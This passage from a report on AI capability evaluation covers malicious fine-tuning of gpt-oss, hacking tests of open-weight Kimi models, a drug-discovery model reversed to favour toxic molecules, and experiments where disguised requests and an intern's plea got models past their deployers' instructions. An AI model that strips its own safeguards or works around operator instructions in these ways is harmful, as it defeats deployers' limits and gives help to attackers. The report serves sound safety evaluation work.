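An open-weight release therefore has as many deployment contexts as there are people running the model, and some of them run a version that the developer never tested. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers must assess a range of possible variants. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release.

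Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on jailbreaks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and a few well-resourced actors can match the model's original developer. A professional team can strip out the safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download, as people have already done with thousands of models. So even when a model's typical user is unskilled, an evaluator also has to consider what one skilled person could do to the model and share.

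A model's large size offers some protection against malicious changes. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end graphics chip, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. Tse and colleagues expect malicious changes to the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless and commonly used. If a hospital trains a downloaded model to write discharge letters, the model may write good letters but also become more likely to explain how to misuse a drug. A test of its letter-writing would not reveal this change.

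### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated potential harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, these OpenAI researchers retrained a near-final version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

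They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain a finished model but could not build a comparable one from scratch. To approximate the best such attacker, they used OpenAI's own most effective reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

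The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it on a mix of public and internal questions and taught it to use a web browser while it reasoned, because browsing had helped earlier models on biology tests. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where it was furthest behind human experts.

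For cybersecurity, the team trained the model in a computer terminal on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had web access here too, so they blocked the sites that held solutions.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, a threshold in its safety framework. A model that reaches High in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Some of the biology tests also had scores from human experts.

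| Test | Result for gpt-oss | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Released version 0%, because it refused; retrained version above the expert level of about 20% | Below o3, within the margin of error of the three open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | Retrained version strong | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
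| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Retrained version below the expert level of 54% | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting experts' own unpublished protocols | Retraining not needed for a lead over the open models | Retrained version below o3 |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Retrained version similar to o3 on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
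| Professional-level capture the flag | Slight gain from retraining, within the margin of error | Below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0% before and after retraining | o3 also 0% |

If the team had tested only the released version, they would have recorded a zero on the written questions about biological threats and missed that the model could be made to outscore experts. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, and the first stage of retraining removed those refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to that stage and to the browser.

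The released version was already a good guide to the model's hacking ability, because it never refused the cybersecurity tasks. It failed mostly because of poor agentic skills: it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Even after training with the browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of attempts. The team also had it imitate successful solutions from a stronger model and choose among several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points.

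They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker using private machines to search public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how these results informed the release decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained model's score.

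Testing only the unaltered model might well have led to the same decision, since it had not reached High either, but the evidence would have been weaker. A model that scores zero because it refuses could be above or below the threshold, and OpenAI would have released it without knowing which.

The study's weaknesses bias its results in opposite directions. The team retrained only gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with other open models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they used limited training data and simple scaffolding, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a better attacker might get further. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio worked with it on some of the tests and METR gave feedback. Wallace and colleagues warn that small marginal risks can add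 up over successive releases.

### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

The open-weight models of 2026 are much better at hacking than gpt-oss was. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

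ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how far it gets towards turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

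The institutes also ran K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest US models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models in earlier tests had completed it in six or seven.

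The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar view. It describes K3 as much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but K3's research into software flaws did not reach a confirmed break-in.

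K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests. The US models had their deployed safeguards switched off, which was the right choice for comparing capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. For an attacker with only public access, the practical gap may be much smaller than 32 against 76, and the weaker model could be more useful on some tasks because it doesn't refuse. The size of the gap depends on how well the safeguards resist a determined user, which evaluators can learn only by testing the closed models as deployed.

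*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, estimates how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The testers used 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the long attacks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The testers made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so they think their results slightly underestimate what those models can do.

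AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These protections help, but they cover only that developer's product. Some months later, anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability and run it without these protections.

### Removing hacking material from the training data

Users who have a model's weights can switch off external filters, so a developer may try to limit what the model learns. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and released as open weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes a model's skills and behaviour.

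Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training increased. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Both had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into working attacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

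The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But that 9.5-point loss is only about a sixth of the 57.2 points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3. The released model is still far better at this kind of attack than its predecessor.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. K3.1 Pro meets that standard on Moonshot's own figures, since the company places it behind the best closed models, and DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. A developer can meet this standard and still release a very capable attack tool, as long as someone else has a better one.

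Neither of Moonshot's two main figures is for a version that an outsider has retrained. The released model kept its general coding skill, so an attacker with a set of security exercises might recover the lost points with little effort. To find out, an evaluator would have to retrain the released model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

Results from biology suggest that filtering training data sometimes works. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the initial training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and Tse and colleagues report that such models resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched after training. Yet OpenAI roughly halved the biology data for gpt-oss, and the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data was not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues suspect that the result depends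 on how developers filter, and that removing an entire field works better than removing a narrow topic. They leave open whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on three new simulated networks with stronger security, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. K3.1 Pro completed one 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Neither model broke into the hardest network.

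Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled. K3.1 Pro refused nothing as released, so the testers didn't need to alter it. They did not test the exploit-writing skill that Moonshot had measured, so their results don't conflict with Moonshot's. With only 10 to 12 attempts per network, they could also have missed a modest difference between the models.

K3.1 Pro and the hacking tests of gpt-oss both show that when a model doesn't refuse, an evaluator can learn a good deal about its dangerous abilities without retraining it. Retraining matters most when refusals hide what a model can do. In either case, the test plan has to include dangerous abilities, and a plan based on Kimi's intended uses in coding and financial research might not.

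### Assessing the worst version

Tse and colleagues turn worst-case testing into a general procedure for open-weight releases. Before publishing the weights, the developer attacks its own model with methods an outsider could use, including fine-tuning, editing the weights directly, compressing the model and merging it with another. The developer assesses the most dangerous ability a well-resourced actor could extract, then compares it with what existing models and tools offer.

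The result places the release in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish in full, but only if the risk remains acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as for the original. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in this way, first having vetted security partners test the model, then widening access, and finally publishing the weights.

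Tse and colleagues set a lower bar for danger in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because no account checks or usage monitoring will restrict their users. They also consider society's defences, such as checks on DNA orders and the quality of cybersecurity, so whether a model is acceptable could depend on how well defended a society is. But a developer can't confine published weights to well-defended societies. Context still matters in this assessment, but mainly through the state of the world's defences rather than the developer's plans for the product.

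Simulated tampering gives a better estimate of what outsiders could extract than testing the released model does, but someone with better data or methods could still exceed that estimate. Barnett and Thiergart's point about lower bounds therefore still holds, and the framework overstates the case when it describes tampering as giving a tighter upper bound. Published weights also remain available while attack methods improve, and developers cannot test a model against methods that don't exist yet.

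Worst-case testing can also overstate the risk, since few attackers have a million dollars and an expert team. Withholding the weights has drawbacks too. AISI points out that organisations can run open models without sending their data to a provider, and that some safety research requires access to weights. The framework partly allows for this by setting only light measures for models well below the frontier.

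### Fine-tuning a model that stays with its developer

Keeping weights private does not always prevent these problems, because some companies that do so also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer uses the altered copy through the company's interface. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards in this way. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies demonstrating harmful tampering used such services.

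A rule that restricts only the publication of weights therefore misses part of the fine-tuning problem. The developer's evaluation of its standard model doesn't cover copies that customers fine-tune, and a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Fine-tuning on so few examples would also fall well below the EU AI Act's threshold for treating the customer as a new model provider.

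Keeping the weights private still makes a large difference, because the company can inspect the uploaded examples, test the altered copy, filter its output and shut it down. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, and an inspector looking for harmful examples would let it through, but the company can still find out if the copy misbehaves. For both hosted and open models, it is useful for an evaluator to ask who can alter the model and whether anyone will test the result.

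### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

Repurposing can be a risk even for a model with one narrow task. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, describes the best-known case. Urbina and Ekins worked at a small American company that used a model to propose new molecules as possible medicines. The model predicted toxicity so that it could avoid harmful compounds. For a conference on threats from chemical and biological weapons, they reversed this so that the model favored toxic molecules instead.

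In less than six hours, the model produced about 40,000 candidate molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known nerve agents that had not been in the training data. Others were new, and the model predicted that some of them would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The researchers wrote that they had spent years using such software to improve health without considering how someone might misuse it.

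The experiment shows that repurposing was quick and needed no new scientific discovery, but it leaves the usefulness of the results uncertain. Finding known agents confirms that the search could identify real poisons, though rediscovering a documented weapon adds little to what a hostile chemist could already look up. Urbina and colleagues had only computer predictions for the new molecules. They did not make any of them or examine whether anyone could.

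No public experiment has shown that those new molecules are as toxic as predicted, and few laboratories could responsibly run one. Predictions also tend to be less reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data. Anyone who wanted to use such a compound would still have to make and deliver it. The case is therefore good evidence that a model built for a harmless purpose can still be harmful, but weak evidence about how much it would help someone obtain a weapon.

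The drug-discovery experiment also complicates the contrast between general-purpose and narrow models. The model was as narrow as a bank's lending model, but its intended job required the dangerous skill, predicting toxicity. An evaluator who chose tests based on intended use would check how accurately the model predicts toxicity, because chemists need to avoid toxic compounds. A high score would also mean the model could be useful to someone searching for poisons.

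## Experiments that leave the model unaltered: instructions, tools and scaffolding

Most people who adapt a model to a new use never change its weights. They write instructions that give it a job, connect it to a browser or a database, or let it keep trying until something works. Companies use instructions mainly to restrict a general-purpose model to their own use, while tools and repeated attempts let it do more. If instructions restricted models reliably, a test plan based on the company's intended use would cover most of what a user could get the product to do. In experiments, instructions often failed to restrict models, although the best closed models of 2025 did much better than the rest.

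### Instructions to stay out of diagnosis

Under US rules, software that gives doctors general information to support a decision need not count as a medical device, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment does. This is particularly so in an emergency, when the doctor has no time to check the reasoning. Most language models carry a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate them as devices. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, a short 2025 paper by Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, tested whether instructions could limit GPT-4 and Llama-3 to the kind of support that need not count as a device.

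The researchers opened every conversation with the same instruction: the model was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and it therefore must not give specific directives, especially in a severe and urgent illness. They then asked for advice on preventive care for an invented patient. Next they described an emergency suited to the clinic: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally they tried a jailbreak in which the user pleads that he is only an intern and doesn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request, and then repeated everything with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instruction.

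| Share of answers with device-like advice | GPT-4, instruction only | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, instruction only | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

GPT-4 broke the instruction in every emergency, and the 48 examples changed neither model's overall rate, so the jailbreak was unnecessary. GPT-4 broke the instruction less often after the plea, perhaps because it had already told the user what to do.

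The zeros for preventive care hide some device-like advice that Llama-3 began to give. With the instruction alone, it began to give such advice in one of five family medicine answers and three of five psychiatry answers, before an apology replaced the text on the screen. The researchers used Llama-3 through a web browser, so the apology probably came from a filter on the website, and anyone running the downloaded weights would have seen the advice.

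The suggestions that crossed the line were not necessarily harmful. Weissman and colleagues judged them all clinically appropriate. Many were standard first aid, such as naloxone for an opioid overdose, though others, such as starting intravenous antibiotics, suited only a trained clinician. The verdict seems generous for Llama-3's suggestion of aspirin for a stroke, since some strokes are bleeds, which aspirin can worsen. But obeying the instruction could also do harm, for example if a tool withheld the advice to inject adrenaline when a patient was in anaphylaxis. The experiment therefore measures how well a stated purpose restrains a model, and gives little evidence of how dangerous the unrestrained answers are.

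Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models, that other prompts might have worked better, and that they did not study real clinical work. The study also used only five scenarios, and both models date from 2024.

### Keeping an assistant to its job

In *OffTopicEval*, a much larger test, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measure what the household goods shop would want from its assistant. They call it "operational safety" and define it as a model's ability to answer questions that belong to its assigned job and refuse those that don't. They gave each model 21 jobs in turn, including helping bank customers, answering staff questions in a human resources department and scheduling medical appointments. Detailed instructions for each job set out the role, the permitted and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply for off-topic questions and some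 worked examples.

The researchers then put three kinds of question to each model:

- In-scope questions, 50 for each job, which GPT-5 wrote and three people checked.
- Plain off-topic questions, 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions on factual subjects such as mathematics.
- Disguised off-topic questions, the same exam questions after another model had rewritten them to look like part of the job. An algebra problem might, for instance, become a puzzle about appointment slots. The rewriting kept the correct answer the same in about 99% of cases.

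They tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. These are some of the results in English.

| Model | In-scope questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
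| gpt-oss-120b | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Lei and colleagues give each model a single score by averaging the two refusal rates and taking the harmonic mean of that average and the share of in-scope questions answered. The harmonic mean is low when either number is low, so a model that answers everything scores zero. Llama-3.3 refused 37% of off-topic questions on average and answered 99.6% of in-scope ones, so its score is 2 × 99.6 × 37 / (99.6 + 37), or about 54.

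Llama-3.3 refused most plain exam questions but almost none of the disguised ones. Most of the open-weight models showed the same pattern, including in Chinese and Hindi. The paper concludes that all the models it evaluated are highly unsafe in this sense, which is too strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which both scored above 97. But a refusal rate, like a capability score, depends on how hard the tester tried. The researchers got ChatGPT and an earlier Claude Opus model to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further, with a method they keep private.

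In another experiment, Llama-3.3 acted as a human resources helper and refused 69% of disguised questions when each came in a fresh conversation. Once it had answered one such question, it refused only 3% of those that followed in the same conversation. An evaluator who resets the conversation after every question would miss this drop.

Lei and colleagues also tried two simple remedies, in which the deployer adds a sentence or so after the user's message. In the first, the deployer tells the model to forget the text above, return to its original instructions and then respond. This raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still answered 98% of in-scope questions. In the second, the deployer asks the model to restate the question in its shortest form before responding, which removes the disguise. Either remedy raised GPT-5's overall score by about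 three points.

The same sentences made some models worse at answering in-scope questions. When Gemma-3 (27B) was told to return to its instructions, it refused far more disguised questions, but the share of in-scope questions it answered fell from 74% to 37%. The Mistral model's share in Hindi fell from 67% to 19%. A shop that copied the remedy from a competitor could end up with an assistant that fails to answer most in-scope questions from Hindi-speaking customers. The shop would have to test the remedy on its own model and in the languages its customers use.

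The off-topic questions were harmless, and a scheduling assistant that does someone's algebra costs its owner a few cents. Lei and colleagues treat the failure as a sign that other safeguards may fail too. That goes further than their evidence, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests whatever job a deployer assigns, and a model that does algebra against instructions may still refuse to write attack code. The results do establish that, on most of these open-weight models, a user could reach general abilities by lightly disguising a request, despite detailed instructions. For test planning, instructions are a safeguard whose failure rate the evaluator can measure. All of these models are more than a year old, and the gap between the best closed models and the rest suggests that newer ones may stay on task better.

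### Getting more from the same weights

The Naptime project got much better performance from GPT-4 Turbo through scaffolding alone, but gains of this kind are hard to compare across tasks. For example, it is unclear whether a gain of 66 points on software flaws is bigger than a gain of 10 on a mathematics exam.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. They add an improvement to a model trained with an amount of computing C, and measure its score. They then estimate C′, the amount of computing needed to reach the same score by training a bigger model without the improvement. The gain is the ratio C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on that test as much as training with five times the computing would have.

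One case Davidson and colleagues examine is LATS, an agent program that lets a model explore several lines of action, run the code it has written and review what went wrong. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. They estimate that OpenAI used about ten times as much computing to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, so the improvement from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computing. However, LATS takes more computing to run. It tries five branches at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per branch, for a total of up to 80 calls, where an ordinary prompt needs one.

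These are some of the techniques in their survey that leave the answering model's weights alone.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, against an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Running it inside the LATS agent | Over 10 on programming problems | About 80 times |
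| Having a separately trained checker pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | 200 times |
| Generating a million candidate programs instead of a thousand | Over 100 on programming problems | 1,000 times |

The survey also covers tools and memory. On factual and mathematical questions, a small model taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat one with 20 times the training. Letting a model look up similar text while it worked gave a gain above 43 on one dataset and smaller gains on others. Both methods required some extra training, so they changed the model as well as its setting. Developers now generally teach models to use tools before release, and a deployer can often add a tool just by connecting it.

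Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, often with only enough data for a lower bound, and they don't put much confidence in any single figure. One estimate of about 400, for LATS on a question-answering test, rests on two data points. The gains are also narrower than the unit suggests, because a calculator improves a model's arithmetic, while five times the training would improve nearly everything it does. Developers have since built some of these gains into the models by training them to reason at length unprompted, so asking a model to think step by step probably adds much less in 2026 than it did in 2022.

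The running costs column may matter more than the gains column when choosing tests. A shop that answers thousands of customers a day won't pay 80 times the price for each answer, so it will choose light scaffolding and test the model with that. Someone who needs only one working attack on one hospital can afford 80 calls, or even 1,000.

Repeated attempts show how much that extra spending can buy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

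1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries looks useless to a customer, but the chance of at least one success rises to 10% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The extra tries help only if the person making them can recognise the one that worked. A program can check in seconds whether an exploit opens the target system, while checking a laboratory procedure can take weeks and a supply of materials. Extra attempts should therefore add more to the risk from hacking than to the risk from biological weapons.

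### Factoring a record number

The agents in Davidson and colleagues' survey were weak by current standards. In one set of tests, they could search a file system for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. In September 2026, coding agents twice helped break a cryptography record.

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. In 1991, the company behind it published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The previous public record, set in 2020, was for factoring an 829-bit number. In early September, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. How he did it was unclear at first. Hall wrote the next day in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting reports from Cognition's own agent,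 Devin. A later Root.cz report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits graphics chips (GPUs) and AI agents.

The record that followed is better documented. In *RSA-896*, Stephen Weis (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, published the two prime factors of an 896-bit number and wrote that he had found them with Claude on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the work ran on idle GPUs. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

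Weis wrote that the factoring method itself had not become meaningfully faster and that the 2,048-bit keys now in use are unaffected, according to a Japanese account by technews (2026), *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*. In the same account, he wrote that 1,024-bit keys, which some old equipment may still rely on, are now vulnerable to many organisations that own a data centre full of GPUs.

Adapting a mathematical program to run on GPUs is an ordinary job for a coding agent. An evaluator who chose tests based on the product's intended use might well include a task like it, and would record a success if the new program ran correctly. The test would give no one a reason to ask what the program was for. The same was true of the drug-discovery model, whose makers needed it to predict toxicity well.

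But the result depended heavily on the agent's surroundings. Without a thousand idle GPUs, the same agent would have written good software but would not have found the prime factors. People could also have factored the number without the agent. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the team behind the 2020 record, told Hall that factoring RSA-260 was "certainly feasible" and should take about three times as much computing as the earlier number. So the agents mostly added skilled engineering time, which is still valuable to an attacker who has the hardware but lacks the engineers.

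Google DeepMind's agents contributed more to the attack itself. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure.

### Designing proteins with a general-purpose model

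Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised models trained on protein structures. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models doing this work by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, the models designed small proteins to attach to a chosen target, often an early step towards a drug. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11% of the designs bound.

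Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% reflects the performance of GPT-6 together with its tools. Binding is also far from showing an effect in the body, good or bad. Still, a product description for a chat assistant would give an evaluator no reason to test protein design.

Anthropic reported higher rates for Claude Science, which is meant for scientific work. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, the system found binders for 14 of 15 targets. About 26.7% of designs bound when the system ran on Claude Mythos Preview, and 22.6% when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Adaptyv Bio, which helped test the designs in the laboratory, judged Claude "at least expert-level" at orchestrating openly available protein design tools.

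The percentages are not a fair comparison of GPT-6 and Claude, because the targets and set-ups differed. They also can't be used to work out how much the tools contributed, which would require running the same model on the same targets without tools. But Adaptyv Bio's judgment is about handling tools that anyone can obtain. If the skill is in using those tools, testing the model's biological knowledge without them would understate what a user could do with it.

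Evaluators who scope by capability were already testing protein design. SecureBio, which also worked on the gpt-oss tests, examined an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model that excelled at a range of agentic tasks, including carrying out protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. It also scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio tested protein design because it started from what could help someone misuse biology. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 came five months later.

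### When an evaluator can stop

Critics of capability testing can fairly object that it will never prove a model safe, because an evaluator can always try another prompt, another tool or a thousand more attempts. But a developer doesn't need proof to decide on a release, and an evaluator has several reasonable places to stop.

A positive result is the easiest case. Once a model has shown a dangerous ability, more elicitation may show how far the ability extends but can't overturn the finding. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, a level above High. With its production safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of browser flaws, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for Kimi K3. Better scaffolding couldn't raise Astra's score, so the useful question becomes whether the safeguards hold.

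Negative results are harder to establish, but an evaluator can save effort by removing obstacles that an attacker would have to work around. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, so it didn't have to find a jailbreak to get past them or work out whether a low score was due to the filters or the model.

The evaluator can also decide in advance which attacker the test is meant to rule out, as Wallace and colleagues did with their million-dollar attacker, and then try at least as hard as that attacker would. But matching the attacker's number of attempts is not enough. If a model fails all ten attempts in a test, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who also made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

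To do better, the evaluator needs many more attempts than the attacker. After n straight failures, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3/n. To keep an attacker with k attempts below a 5% chance of success, that chance must be at most about 0.051/k. So n must be about 58 times k, which means roughly 5,800 straight failures for an attacker with 100 attempts. This assumes that attempts are independent and equally difficult, which real ones aren't, but it gives a fair idea of the scale. Evaluators can run thousands of short puzzles, but AISI and its partners have typically managed around ten attempts at a simulated network attack that takes an expert 20 hours.

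An evaluator who can't make that many attempts can stop early and leave a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures while a model is still somewhat below the level they consider dangerous. The buffer also allows for scaffolding that nobody has invented yet. Their unit offers one way to size it. If a developer expects the next year's scaffolding to improve a model as much as ten times the training compute would, it can ask whether a model with ten times the training compute would be dangerous, and prepare for that model now.

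The size of the buffer is still a matter of judgment, and figures from a 2023 survey of benchmarks are weak evidence for choosing it. Too large a buffer would hold back models that would have done no harm. A company that hosts its model can start with a modest buffer, test again when better scaffolding appears, and tighten its safeguards if the score rises sharply. A developer that publishes the weights has only one chance to set the buffer, so it has to be large enough to cover every later improvement in scaffolding.

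## Trials with people: where tests of the model alone mislead

Strong elicitation shows what a model can do for someone who knows how to use it. Most people are less skilled. They leave out details and can't always tell good advice from bad, so a model's score may be a poor guide to what they achieve with it. In an uplift trial, researchers measure this directly by randomly assigning some people to work with a model and others to work without one. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

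In two large trials, one in a biology laboratory and one on medical advice, people using AI models were not as successful as the models' high scores suggested. Someone relying on the scores alone would have overestimated the danger in biology and missed a danger in medicine.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti of METR (2026). Righetti then helped run a trial to test whether such models would let a beginner do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

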